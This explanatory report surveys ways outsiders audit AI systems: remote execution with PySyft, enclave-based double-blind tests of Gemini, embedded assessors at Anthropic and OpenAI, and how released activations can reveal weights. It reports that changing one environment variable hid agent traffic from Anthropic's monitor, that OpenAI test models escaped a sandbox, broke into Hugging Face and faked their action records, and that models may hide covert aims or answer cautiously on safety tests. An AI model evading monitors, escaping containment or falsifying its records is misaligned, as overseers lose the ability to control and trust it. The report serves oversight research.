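In 2025, legal directions from the health secretary allowed OpenSAFELY to run a pilot supporting research on any health topic. GP practices had to activate the service, and over 80% had agreed by January 2026, according to minutes from OpenSAFELY (2026). The Bennett Institute invited the first general applications that February in *OpenSAFELY news* (2026). The institute checks that applications are complete and feasible, and NHS England decides whether to approve them. Two advisory groups, one representing GPs, also review each project.

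NHS England now charges £25,000 a year per project, before tax. According to NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform* (2026), £15,000 of this pays for use of the environment, £1,431 for the application, and the rest for supplying data and administration. The price is provisional while NHS England works out what the service costs to run. The pilot ends on 31 March 2027 unless the health secretary extends it.

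The change in scope led to tighter technical limits. Minutes from October 2025 describe a plan to restrict each project to the data it had requested (OpenSAFELY, 2025). Researchers also now request releases through Airlock, which replaced an older manual process.

Because the records stay with their hosts, researchers depend on those hosts. TPP and Optum had provided computing infrastructure without charge, but by January 2026 researchers had lost access to Optum's records while the company and NHS England negotiated funding. By the end of that month, the two had signed an initial contract to restart the service.

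The team is also piloting the software with other data custodians. One pilot uses data from ten English schools, and another runs in an American data centre for the Global Burden of Disease project, which measures illness and early death worldwide. The team has also sketched a separate environment for developing AI on health records, which it expects to need special safeguards and much more computing power. In October 2025 it saw no obvious source of British funding for that work.

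## The case for auditing AI systems by remote execution

If a health service can let outsiders run programs on records they never see, an AI company might let auditors work the same way. OpenMined, which writes free software for analysing other people's confidential data, is the main advocate of this idea. Its *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* (2023) describes the basic exchange, in which an auditor proposes a question, the company approves it, and the auditor receives only the answer.

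If remote execution works, protecting a company's secrets is no longer a reason to avoid scrutiny. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) conclude that AI companies no longer have "conclusive excuses" for turning researchers away. They argue that because the technology now exists, policymakers can concentrate on giving researchers legal support.

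Companies have tried OpenMined's software on the logs of two online platforms, on an old public language model and, in 2026, on one of Google's commercial models. No outsider read a model's internals in any of these trials.

### A question, an approval and an answer

Companies already have three ways to let an auditor examine a system, and *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, finds fault with each. A company can hand over a copy of the system, but it then has little control over what the auditor does with it. It can invite the auditor to its premises, as the American research data centres do with economists, but this excludes anyone who can't pass the vetting or make the journey. Or it can offer an API, an interface through which the auditor's program sends requests to the company's servers. An API can serve many auditors cheaply, but only if they ask the kinds of questions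 the company built it to answer. *OpenMined* adds that a company could refuse any other question by citing the cost of extending the API.

OpenMined's alternative is PySyft, a Python library. The AI company sets up a PySyft server on its own machines and loads it with the confidential material and a mock version of it. The auditor writes her program against the mock version, and the server runs it on the real material if the company approves. The Bundesbank uses a similar process by email.

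Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot serves Spanish speakers worse than English speakers. She could write a program that calculates, from the company's conversation logs, how often users of each language have to repeat a question. The company would release two percentages, and she would never read a conversation. Because she writes the program herself, the company wouldn't need to have anticipated her question.

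OpenMined also wants auditors to study what happens to people after they use an AI product. A film service has a record of what it recommended at midnight, but not of whether the viewer then slept badly. Another organisation may have that information, but the two may not trust each other, or any third organisation, with their records. OpenMined proposes putting both sets of records in a secure enclave, with software that gives each owner a veto over every use. It calls the goal structured transparency, which means that each party learns only what everyone agreed to reveal.

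### Secrets on both sides

An AI auditor may have a lot to hide from a developer, whereas the economist in a research data centre has little to hide from the Census Bureau. A developer that sees the auditor's test questions might train its model on them, even by accident. The questions themselves might also be dangerous, for example if they test knowledge of cyberattacks.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses sets to define the privacy problem between a model's owner and an evaluator. Let Pₘ be the information that the owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and Rₑ the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if these sets overlap (Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅). Similarly, let Pₑ be the information that the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and Rₘ the information that the owner needs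 from the evaluator. The privacy problem is mutual if these sets overlap as well (Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅).

An auditor might need a version of the model without its safeguards, which the developer is reluctant to hand over. The developer might want to read the auditor's code and questions before running them, but the auditor is reluctant to show them. A contract could settle this conflict only if each side trusted the other to keep it.

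The table gives some of the needs and secrets that Bucknall and colleagues describe.

| What the auditor may need | What she would use it for | Why the developer may withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version of the model | Confirming that she tested the one customers use | A different version might do better in the audit |
| A version without safeguards | Finding the most the model can do | Someone could misuse it |
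| Training data | Telling reasoning from memory | The data may be costly, private or under copyright |
| Probabilities of the next word | Getting a precise score from fewer runs | They can reveal details of the design |
| Model internals | Using more powerful tests | They may help someone reconstruct the model |
| Details of design and training | Explaining why a behaviour appears | Competitors could copy them |

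Auditors may need a model's training data to judge how impressive its abilities are. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this would be less remarkable if the training data contained many TikZ animals, and people had posted such drawings online. Remote execution could let an auditor count the drawings without receiving the data. In *third party evals*, the research group EleutherAI describes a demonstration with OpenMined in which outsiders could query a training dataset that was not public.

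The mutual privacy argument also applies to assurances about which version of a model an auditor tested. The auditor needs to know the version, but the developer has a reason to be vague, because the version that sells best may not be the one that does best in an audit. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let auditors and customers compare versions without learning anything about the design.

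Trask and colleagues find that existing arrangements protect the auditor's secrets particularly badly. When OpenAI's o3 was tested on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, it received only the "semi-private" questions. The benchmark's makers withheld the fully private set because anything sent through OpenAI's interface would have passed through OpenAI's servers. Leaks are a realistic worry, and Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in the training data of about half of 31 models.

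A developer could inflate its score even on a secret test if the auditor let it take the test repeatedly and publish the best result. Trask and colleagues also cite a developer that tried 27 private variants of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best result.

### The Christchurch Call pilot

On 15 March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, responded by founding the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies. Its members promised, among other things, to review whether their algorithms lead users towards terrorist content, but they struggled to agree on how outsiders could examine those algorithms. In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft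 and Twitter announced a project to fund tools for such outside examination, with OpenMined as the developer.

The first phase ended in November 2023. According to the *OpenMined* case study, four outside researchers used PySyft to query data about recommendations at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, a French video platform. They worked remotely, three from the United States and one from Britain.

Beers and Toner describe one study at Dailymotion. The company loaded a server with a table listing each video's title, its tags and a measure of how much its recommendation algorithm recommended the video. It gave the researchers mock data to develop their code with. They proposed to test whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and submitted a program with an explanation of exactly how it would do so. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the program run. The researchers found that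 the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows. According to OpenDP, a project that makes differential privacy software, each row recorded the post that the algorithm had ranked first in one user's feed in one session. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one record can change the distribution of published results. LinkedIn required the researchers to use OpenDP's software for every query. It also gave each researcher a privacy budget, a cap on the total privacy loss from all their queries, which PySyft enforced automatically.

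The first researcher produced basic statistics on both platforms, and the others built their projects on them. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) compares LinkedIn posts in 18 industries with each industry's share of American employment. The project also compared how the two platforms distributed their recommendations. The top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn's algorithm spread content more evenly. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia wrote the technical report, which OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* summarises.

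This pilot is good evidence that a company will let outsiders analyse real confidential data if the data stay on its own servers. The researchers chose a question whose answer might have embarrassed Dailymotion, and Dailymotion approved it. Beers and Toner report that neither side needed an extensive legal review, because the researchers never saw the data.

But the researchers studied logs of recommendations, not the model that made them. A log shows what an algorithm recommended but not why. Suppose posts about software fill 20% of the top places on LinkedIn, although software employs only 5% of workers. The algorithm might favour software, or people in software might post more. LinkedIn's data contained only the top post in each session, so a researcher couldn't compare it with the posts the algorithm didn't put first. She would need to see those too or, better, run the algorithm on posts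 she chose herself. Dailymotion's figure is open to a similar doubt, because some videos would be more popular than others under almost any algorithm.

Differential privacy also protected the users in the logs rather than the ranking algorithm. It limits what a result can reveal about one person's feed, but not what many results together can reveal about how the platform ranks posts. LinkedIn's managers could accept that risk for a few descriptive statistics. The developer of a language model would have more reason to worry, because the auditor would be asking about the model itself.

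None of OpenMined's reported findings concerns terrorist content, the problem that prompted the project. The published accounts also come largely from people with ties to the software. Buckley was on OpenMined's team in a later trial, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (2026) thanks Beers and Toner's research centre for early funding and support. These ties give little reason to doubt the modest findings, but more reason for caution about the larger claims. For example, a pilot with two recommendation logs can't establish what the government case study concludes from it, that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to oversight of AI systems.

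### A rehearsal with GPT-2

At Dailymotion, only the company had something to protect. In 2024, OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute to test a procedure meant to protect both sides. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as a trial of whether two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement.

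Both sides used public material instead of real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of one of its own. The institute supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions, in place of a confidential test. Each organisation set up its own PySyft server with the "secret" material and a mock version of it. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mock versions and submitted it with rules for how an enclave on Microsoft's cloud could use the material and who would receive the results. Both organisations read and signed the code. Their servers then sent the model and the questions over encrypted connections to the enclave, which ran the code, delivered the results to the researcher and shut down.

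Creating, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the evaluation and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. This part is almost meaningless for such a small job, and the team itself considers it uninteresting. The total matters more, because people spent nearly 27 minutes of it agreeing on a simple program that neither side had any reason to refuse. At that rate, a hundred approvals would take about 45 hours of meetings.

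The trial hid less than a real audit would have to. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, though not the questions, and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers. That did no harm with GPT-2, but developers now often keep the architecture secret. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also warn that a large model would run on many chips, and that the timing of traffic between them could reveal something about its design. They say this problem still has to be studied and solved. Beers and Toner therefore overstate the progress when they write that scaling up needs engineering work but that the foundational research is done.

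### The double-blind test of Gemini

Two years later Google put one of its models through a similar procedure. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the result in August. The test was "double-blind" in the sense that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' questions.

Two evaluators tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, the auditing institute that joined Apollo Research in calling for white-box access, used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. These questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered hazards such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

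Trask and colleagues, who include staff from all the organisations involved, set out the procedure:

1. The developer publishes a mock interface to the model, and the evaluator writes her test code against it. If the model uses a standard interface, the developer can simply name it.
2. One party starts an enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
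3. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads her questions and test code. Each may black out parts of the code.
5. Each party reads what it can of the other's code, checks that the hidden parts use only permitted functions, and approves or refuses the computation.
6. If both approve, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose. The enclave then shuts down.

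Two of these steps, the attestation and the hidden code, replace much of the trust that a contract would otherwise require.

**Attestation.** An enclave runs several layers of software, from the firmware through the operating system to PySyft, and a flaw in any of them could expose the secrets. Each layer computes a fingerprint of the next before handing over control. The chip signs a statement containing these fingerprints, which change if any layer changes. Each party also sends the enclave a fresh random number to include in the statement, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new. The enclave also includes a newly made encryption key, so each party can be sure that its encrypted connection ends inside that enclave.

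A fingerprint identifies a piece of software but doesn't reveal what the software does. To find out, the parties need its source code and a way to turn that code into exactly the same file every time. Anyone can then rebuild the software and check that the fingerprints match. If somebody has substituted a different program, one honest person can expose the switch by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch. The code for the lowest layers is secret, so only the chip maker can check them this way, and the parties have to trust the chip maker for those layers.

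Attestation also does not cover anything loaded after the enclave's software has been fingerprinted. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes this flaw in an enclave system for WhatsApp messages. The system loaded its configuration files after this step, so a malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used them to load harmful code while the attestation still looked correct. The security firm found 28 problems, eight of them serious.

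Computer scientists often explain joint computation with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. They could agree on a short program, check that an enclave is running it, and enter their figures. The program would then return only the name of the richer one. This works because both can read the program. In an AI audit, however, the developer may regard the code that runs its model as a trade secret, and the evaluator may want to hide how she scores the answers.

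Trask and colleagues propose checking what hidden code can do without showing what it does. Code for a language model mostly calls standard functions in public libraries such as PyTorch. A function that adds two lists of numbers, for example, reveals no trade secret and can't open a network connection. OpenMined's tool syft-restrict checks that a hidden passage calls only functions on an allowlist, a list of permitted ones. If the list excludes every function that could send data out, the evaluator knows the hidden passage can't copy her questions to the developer.

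This check addresses leaks, so honesty depends on other safeguards. A developer's hidden code could use only permitted arithmetic and still make the model answer more cautiously when a question resembles a safety test. The evaluator's hidden code could leak some of the model's weights to her, because even a program that only adds and multiplies can pack them into the numbers it returns. Trask and colleagues would also keep functions that leak the developer's property off the evaluator's list, but whether an addition leaks anything depends on what it adds, so the developer would still have to examine the results.

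The Gemini test avoided that difficulty because the evaluators wanted ordinary text. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Google gave away little by releasing these answers because it sends its customers the same kind of output every day. The test measured the model's behavior, and no one read its weights, activations or gradients.

### What the Gemini test left to trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the test fell short of their design. Gemini's code relied on some of Google's proprietary functions, and rewriting it to use only public ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, and the allowlist could not cover the rest. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

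The attestation also depended on Google, so AVERI had to rely on Google for part of its assurance that the company could not read the questions. Google publishes the source code and expected fingerprints of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't build an identical copy because the process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud provider was also the company whose model AVERI was testing. AVERI still had the protection of hardware from Intel and Nvidia.

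An evaluator could avoid some of this by renting the enclave from another company, as the GPT-2 trial did. Google would then have to send Gemini's weights to a competitor's data centre and rely on the encryption, which would be stronger evidence that developers trust the technology.

Trask and colleagues found that computing power was no longer the main obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) supports this finding, putting the overhead of encrypting traffic between the processor and the graphics chip at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. The slow part was arranging legal agreements and getting people to review code. Trask and colleagues hope that standard checks will eventually reduce this to something like the padlock that browsers show beside a secure web address. An evaluator could use such a padlock to confirm that an enclave is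 running the right software, but a developer would still have to decide whether to approve an unfamiliar program, so the time spent reviewing code may be harder to save than the time spent checking attestations.

Outsiders learned little about Gemini from the exercise because Trask and colleagues do not report how the model scored. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino, 2025) proposes a design that would give the public more information. The enclave would sign benchmark results and publish them in a public register, so users could check that the model they are talking to is one that passed.

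In all these trials, the company could also refuse any computation. Beers and Toner acknowledge this and want legislation to require companies to cooperate with important research they would rather decline.

The same hardware could run programs that examine a model's internals. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes a design by the think tank Pour Demain that would let auditors record activations and steer the model. In tests, it used 33% to 38% more computing. So far, evaluators who need to probe activations or steer a proprietary model have mostly needed access to its weights. According to Trask and colleagues, developers tend to give that access only to people they have close relationships with, such as evaluators they employ.

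## The case for placing assessors inside the developer

An auditor who submits a program has to decide what to measure before writing it. Supporters of embedded assessors argue that an outsider would never think to measure some of the worst problems at an AI developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an embedded assessment as one that gives independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices.

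### Finding out what to ask

METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as programming with little supervision. The system covered only traffic that it identified as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The assessor found that changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads as it runs, gave an agent's traffic a different label, so the system no longer monitored it. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR said this flaw would be "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

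If an auditor had used remote execution instead, she might have submitted a program to calculate how often the monitor caught harmful actions. The program would have run without error, but its result would have covered only the traffic that reached the monitor, so embedding was the better way to find the flaw. Once somebody had found it, a remote program could have checked every week whether it was still there.

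An outsider may also misjudge the records. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, went to OpenAI to investigate. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their actions. An outsider's program written on the assumption that the transcripts were accurate would have given wrong results.

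The investigators asked OpenAI how it had assembled the data and requested a fuller set. They could have done this by email, and Charnock and colleagues claim only that working on site makes such exchanges easier. The investigators also wanted to query the model involved, but could not do so even on site. Their visit was planned for two days and lasted six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000.

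Embedded assessors can also examine a model during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may learn during training to keep a covert aim out of its written reasoning, so the released version can look more trustworthy than an earlier one. This is a good argument for giving auditors the earlier versions but a weaker one for placing them inside the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer could offer those versions through an API or run the evaluator's tests on them itself.

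### What the assessors may see and publish

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work on those terms. OpenAI followed in November with four agreements, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

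The table compares the five arrangements. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some staff |
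| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that arise during training | Model internals |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints and transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |

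Six METR staff have company laptops and office space at Anthropic, which encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the terms of publication. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The architecture category could matter a great deal in an audit of model internals, because a finding about a particular layer may be hard to explain without describing the design.

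OpenAI's assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The other terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's conditions, under which OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

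Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks of access, due to begin in early December, are not "employee-like". Transluce can request more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report any refusals. It may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. The full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

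Goodfire's work comes closest to the audit of internals that the earlier sections describe, since its researchers will analyse what happens inside models during training. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not already approved. These limits weaken the main argument for embedding, which depends on assessors finding things they did not know to ask for. OpenAI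 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards yet, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Charnock and colleagues recommend considerably more, including continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A developer would grant any request for information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would share with the evaluator. Serious concerns would go to the board and, if nothing else worked, to a government body.

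### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likens METR's staff to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Charnock and colleagues also use banking as a model for practical arrangements. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, for example, the bank must provide a lockable room, individual workstations and read-only access to the relevant systems.

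But a bank examiner represents a public authority, and the bank can't make her leave. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Gyges is right that Anthropic can do this, but the March assessment found real flaws in Anthropic's monitoring, so an assessor who can only look and report may still be useful while the company wants her there. A law requiring access would address the assessor's dependence on the company's consent without changing how she works.

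### Vetting without a law behind it

An economist who uses American census records undergoes a background investigation, takes a lifelong oath and risks prison if she discloses them. An agency may also deny her university access. A developer can copy some of these measures, but others require legislation.

Background checks are the easiest to copy. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But a developer could reject an assessor because she is good at finding faults. Nuclear inspection involves a similar risk. According to Charnock and colleagues, states must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency assigns to them, partly to protect industrial secrets.

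Institutional bans would be easy to impose, but a developer could use the threat of one to discourage embarrassing reports as well as leaks. The threat would be serious for an organisation such as METR, which exists largely to examine a few companies' models, whereas a university that loses access to census data can do other research. Someone other than the developer would therefore have to decide when an evaluator deserved a ban.

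Oaths and criminal penalties transfer least well. The economist's oath has force because a statute backs it. An AI assessor is bound mainly by a non-disclosure agreement and by concern for her reputation. Ordinary laws against stealing trade secrets also apply to her, but they do not make her a sworn public official.

Contracts can also restrict where an assessor works next. Charnock and colleagues propose a cooling-off period before she can join one of the developer's competitors, and OpenAI's protocols include such periods. The American banking rule that Charnock and colleagues cite is meant instead to make examiners less likely to go easy on a future employer. It bars certain senior examiners, for one year, from taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. AI assessors also need that protection. Mowshowitz relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than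 $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

The absence of criminal penalties is a weaker objection to embedding assessors than it seems, because developers already trust their own staff with the same secrets under contract, and those staff may be able to move directly to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that an assessor bound by strict enough terms could in some respects pose less risk than an employee.

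### Security risks on and off the premises

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, analyse what could go wrong when outsiders get access. Their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, identifies seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- tampering with the model;
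- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of information;
- stolen or compromised credentials;
- access that persists when it should have ended.

They rate the severity of these risks for six types of access, from sending queries to examining internals, training data and computing infrastructure. They then match each category with technical, procedural or contractual safeguards and assign these to the developer, the evaluator or both. The ratings are indicative and come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so they are more useful for planning safeguards than for estimating how often thefts occur. Google supported the project.

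Embedding reduces some of these risks and increases others. A remote evaluator often needs credentials that work over the internet, and attackers can steal them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys, a code that gives a program access to a service, in March. It also reported that in May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. The stolen key worked only for public models, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An evaluator who uses a company laptop in the developer's office has less for such attackers to find.

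An embedded assessor may overhear a conversation about a training method or see a project unrelated to her assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting her permissions, logging her activity, keeping her away from unrelated work and screening material before it leaves. Research data centres take similar precautions with economists. These precautions have a particular drawback for an embedded assessor, because the more closely a developer controls what she comes across, the less likely she is to find a problem nobody expected.

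Developers may also worry that a court could order the disclosure of an assessor's findings. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They suggest that evaluators agree to warn the developer of any such demand, where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment. They also accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, since an audit that could never reveal anything damaging would give little assurance.

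### Few assessors, close ties and private evidence

Embedded work takes a few people many hours. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one METR study of Anthropic occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on computing, staffing and AI use. Charnock and colleagues expect the work to burden evaluators more than developers, because few organisations are qualified, but they think demand will increase the supply of evaluators. Anthropic is also working with the evaluator SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, but a developer can host only a limited number of outsiders.

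Assessors may also become too close to the people they assess. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors follow stricter rules. Developers have mainly responded by limiting financial ties. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine, and METR took no payment for its study, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Transluce is also unpaid, and OpenAI covers its computing costs. These terms remove an obvious conflict of interest, but assessors may still have friends at the company or want to be invited back.

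Interviews with employees are useful only if the employees speak freely. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI's decision to fire them has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. All three worked on safety, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. They have an obvious interest in the dispute, but if they are right that former colleagues are afraid, a formal right to interview staff may give assessors little useful information.

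Finally, outsiders may have to take an assessor's conclusions on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee that the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off the company continues to assess.

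Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot rest on judgements nobody else can examine, especially when researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests matter as well as access. If the developer keeps the model and the auditor keeps her code, remote execution has an advantage here, because a second auditor could run the same program and compare the results.

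## Which outputs give a model away

Remote execution keeps a model's weights on the developer's machines, but results still go to the auditor, and somebody has to decide which ones are safe to release. Statistical agencies base much of that decision on how many people a figure covers. An average over 5,000 taxpayers reveals almost nothing about any one of them, so a minimum count makes sense. In an audit, however, every result measures the same model's weights, even an average over 5,000 conversations.

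A minimum count would still protect the users whose conversations an auditor analyses, but it would do little to protect the developer's secrets, which need different rules.

### What a developer has to protect

The weights are the most valuable secret, because anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars. A leak is also permanent. Hurel and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved researchers in 2023. Its full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

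Competitors would also like to know a model's architecture and how the developer trained it. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Such secrets can be very small. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) points out that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive.

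An audit's outputs can reveal training data or records of users' conversations. A developer may also want to hide what an unreleased model can do. If an audit reported that a model still in training could design computer chips, competitors would learn what the company was working towards. Some of the information a model can produce is dangerous, such as how to make a weapon or break into a network. Details of the model's safeguards are dangerous too, since people who know how a filter works can get round it more easily.

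These secrets would leak in different forms. Stolen weights would probably be a large table of numbers, but a weapon recipe could be a paragraph of text, and the width of a layer is a single number. A filter designed for one could easily miss the others.

Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to read model internals as a high risk for theft and for accidental exposure. Their category includes both weights and activations, so a reviewer can't use the rating to decide whether a particular set of activations is safe to release. Simple algebra is more useful for that decision.

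### How activations reveal weights

Many of the operations inside a language model are linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of n numbers, x, and multiplies it by a table of weights, W, to produce another list, y:

y = Wx

Each number in y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Its first output is 3 times the first input plus 1 times the second, and its second output is 2 times the first input plus 5 times the second. An auditor doesn't know these four weights, but she has recorded the layer's activations for two tokens:

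| Token | Input x | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (4, 7) |
| B | (1, 2) | (5, 12) |

The two inputs differ only in their second number, which is 1 larger for token B. That difference changed the output by (1, 5), so 1 and 5 must be the weights on the second number. Subtracting (1, 5) from token A's output leaves (3, 2), the weights on the first number, so the auditor now has the whole layer.

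The same method works at any size. If X is a table whose columns are n recorded inputs and Y is the table of matching outputs, then Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹. The only condition is that the inputs are independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. If the layer also adds a constant to each output, the auditor needs one more input-output pair.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16,777,216 weights, and 4,096 independent input-output pairs determine all of them. Each token that passes through the layer produces one pair, so a text of about 3,000 words could be enough. In practice the auditor would probably want more, because computers round activations and many tokens have similar activations, which magnifies the rounding errors.

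Averaging the activations doesn't prevent this. In the example, the average input is (1, 1.5) and the average output is (4.5, 9.5), and W maps one to the other just as it does for each token. Even if a developer released only averages over a million conversations each, enough to meet any minimum count that a statistical agency has set, an auditor could still work out every weight. The auditor would need precise averages from both sides of the layer for 4,096 sufficiently different groups of conversations.

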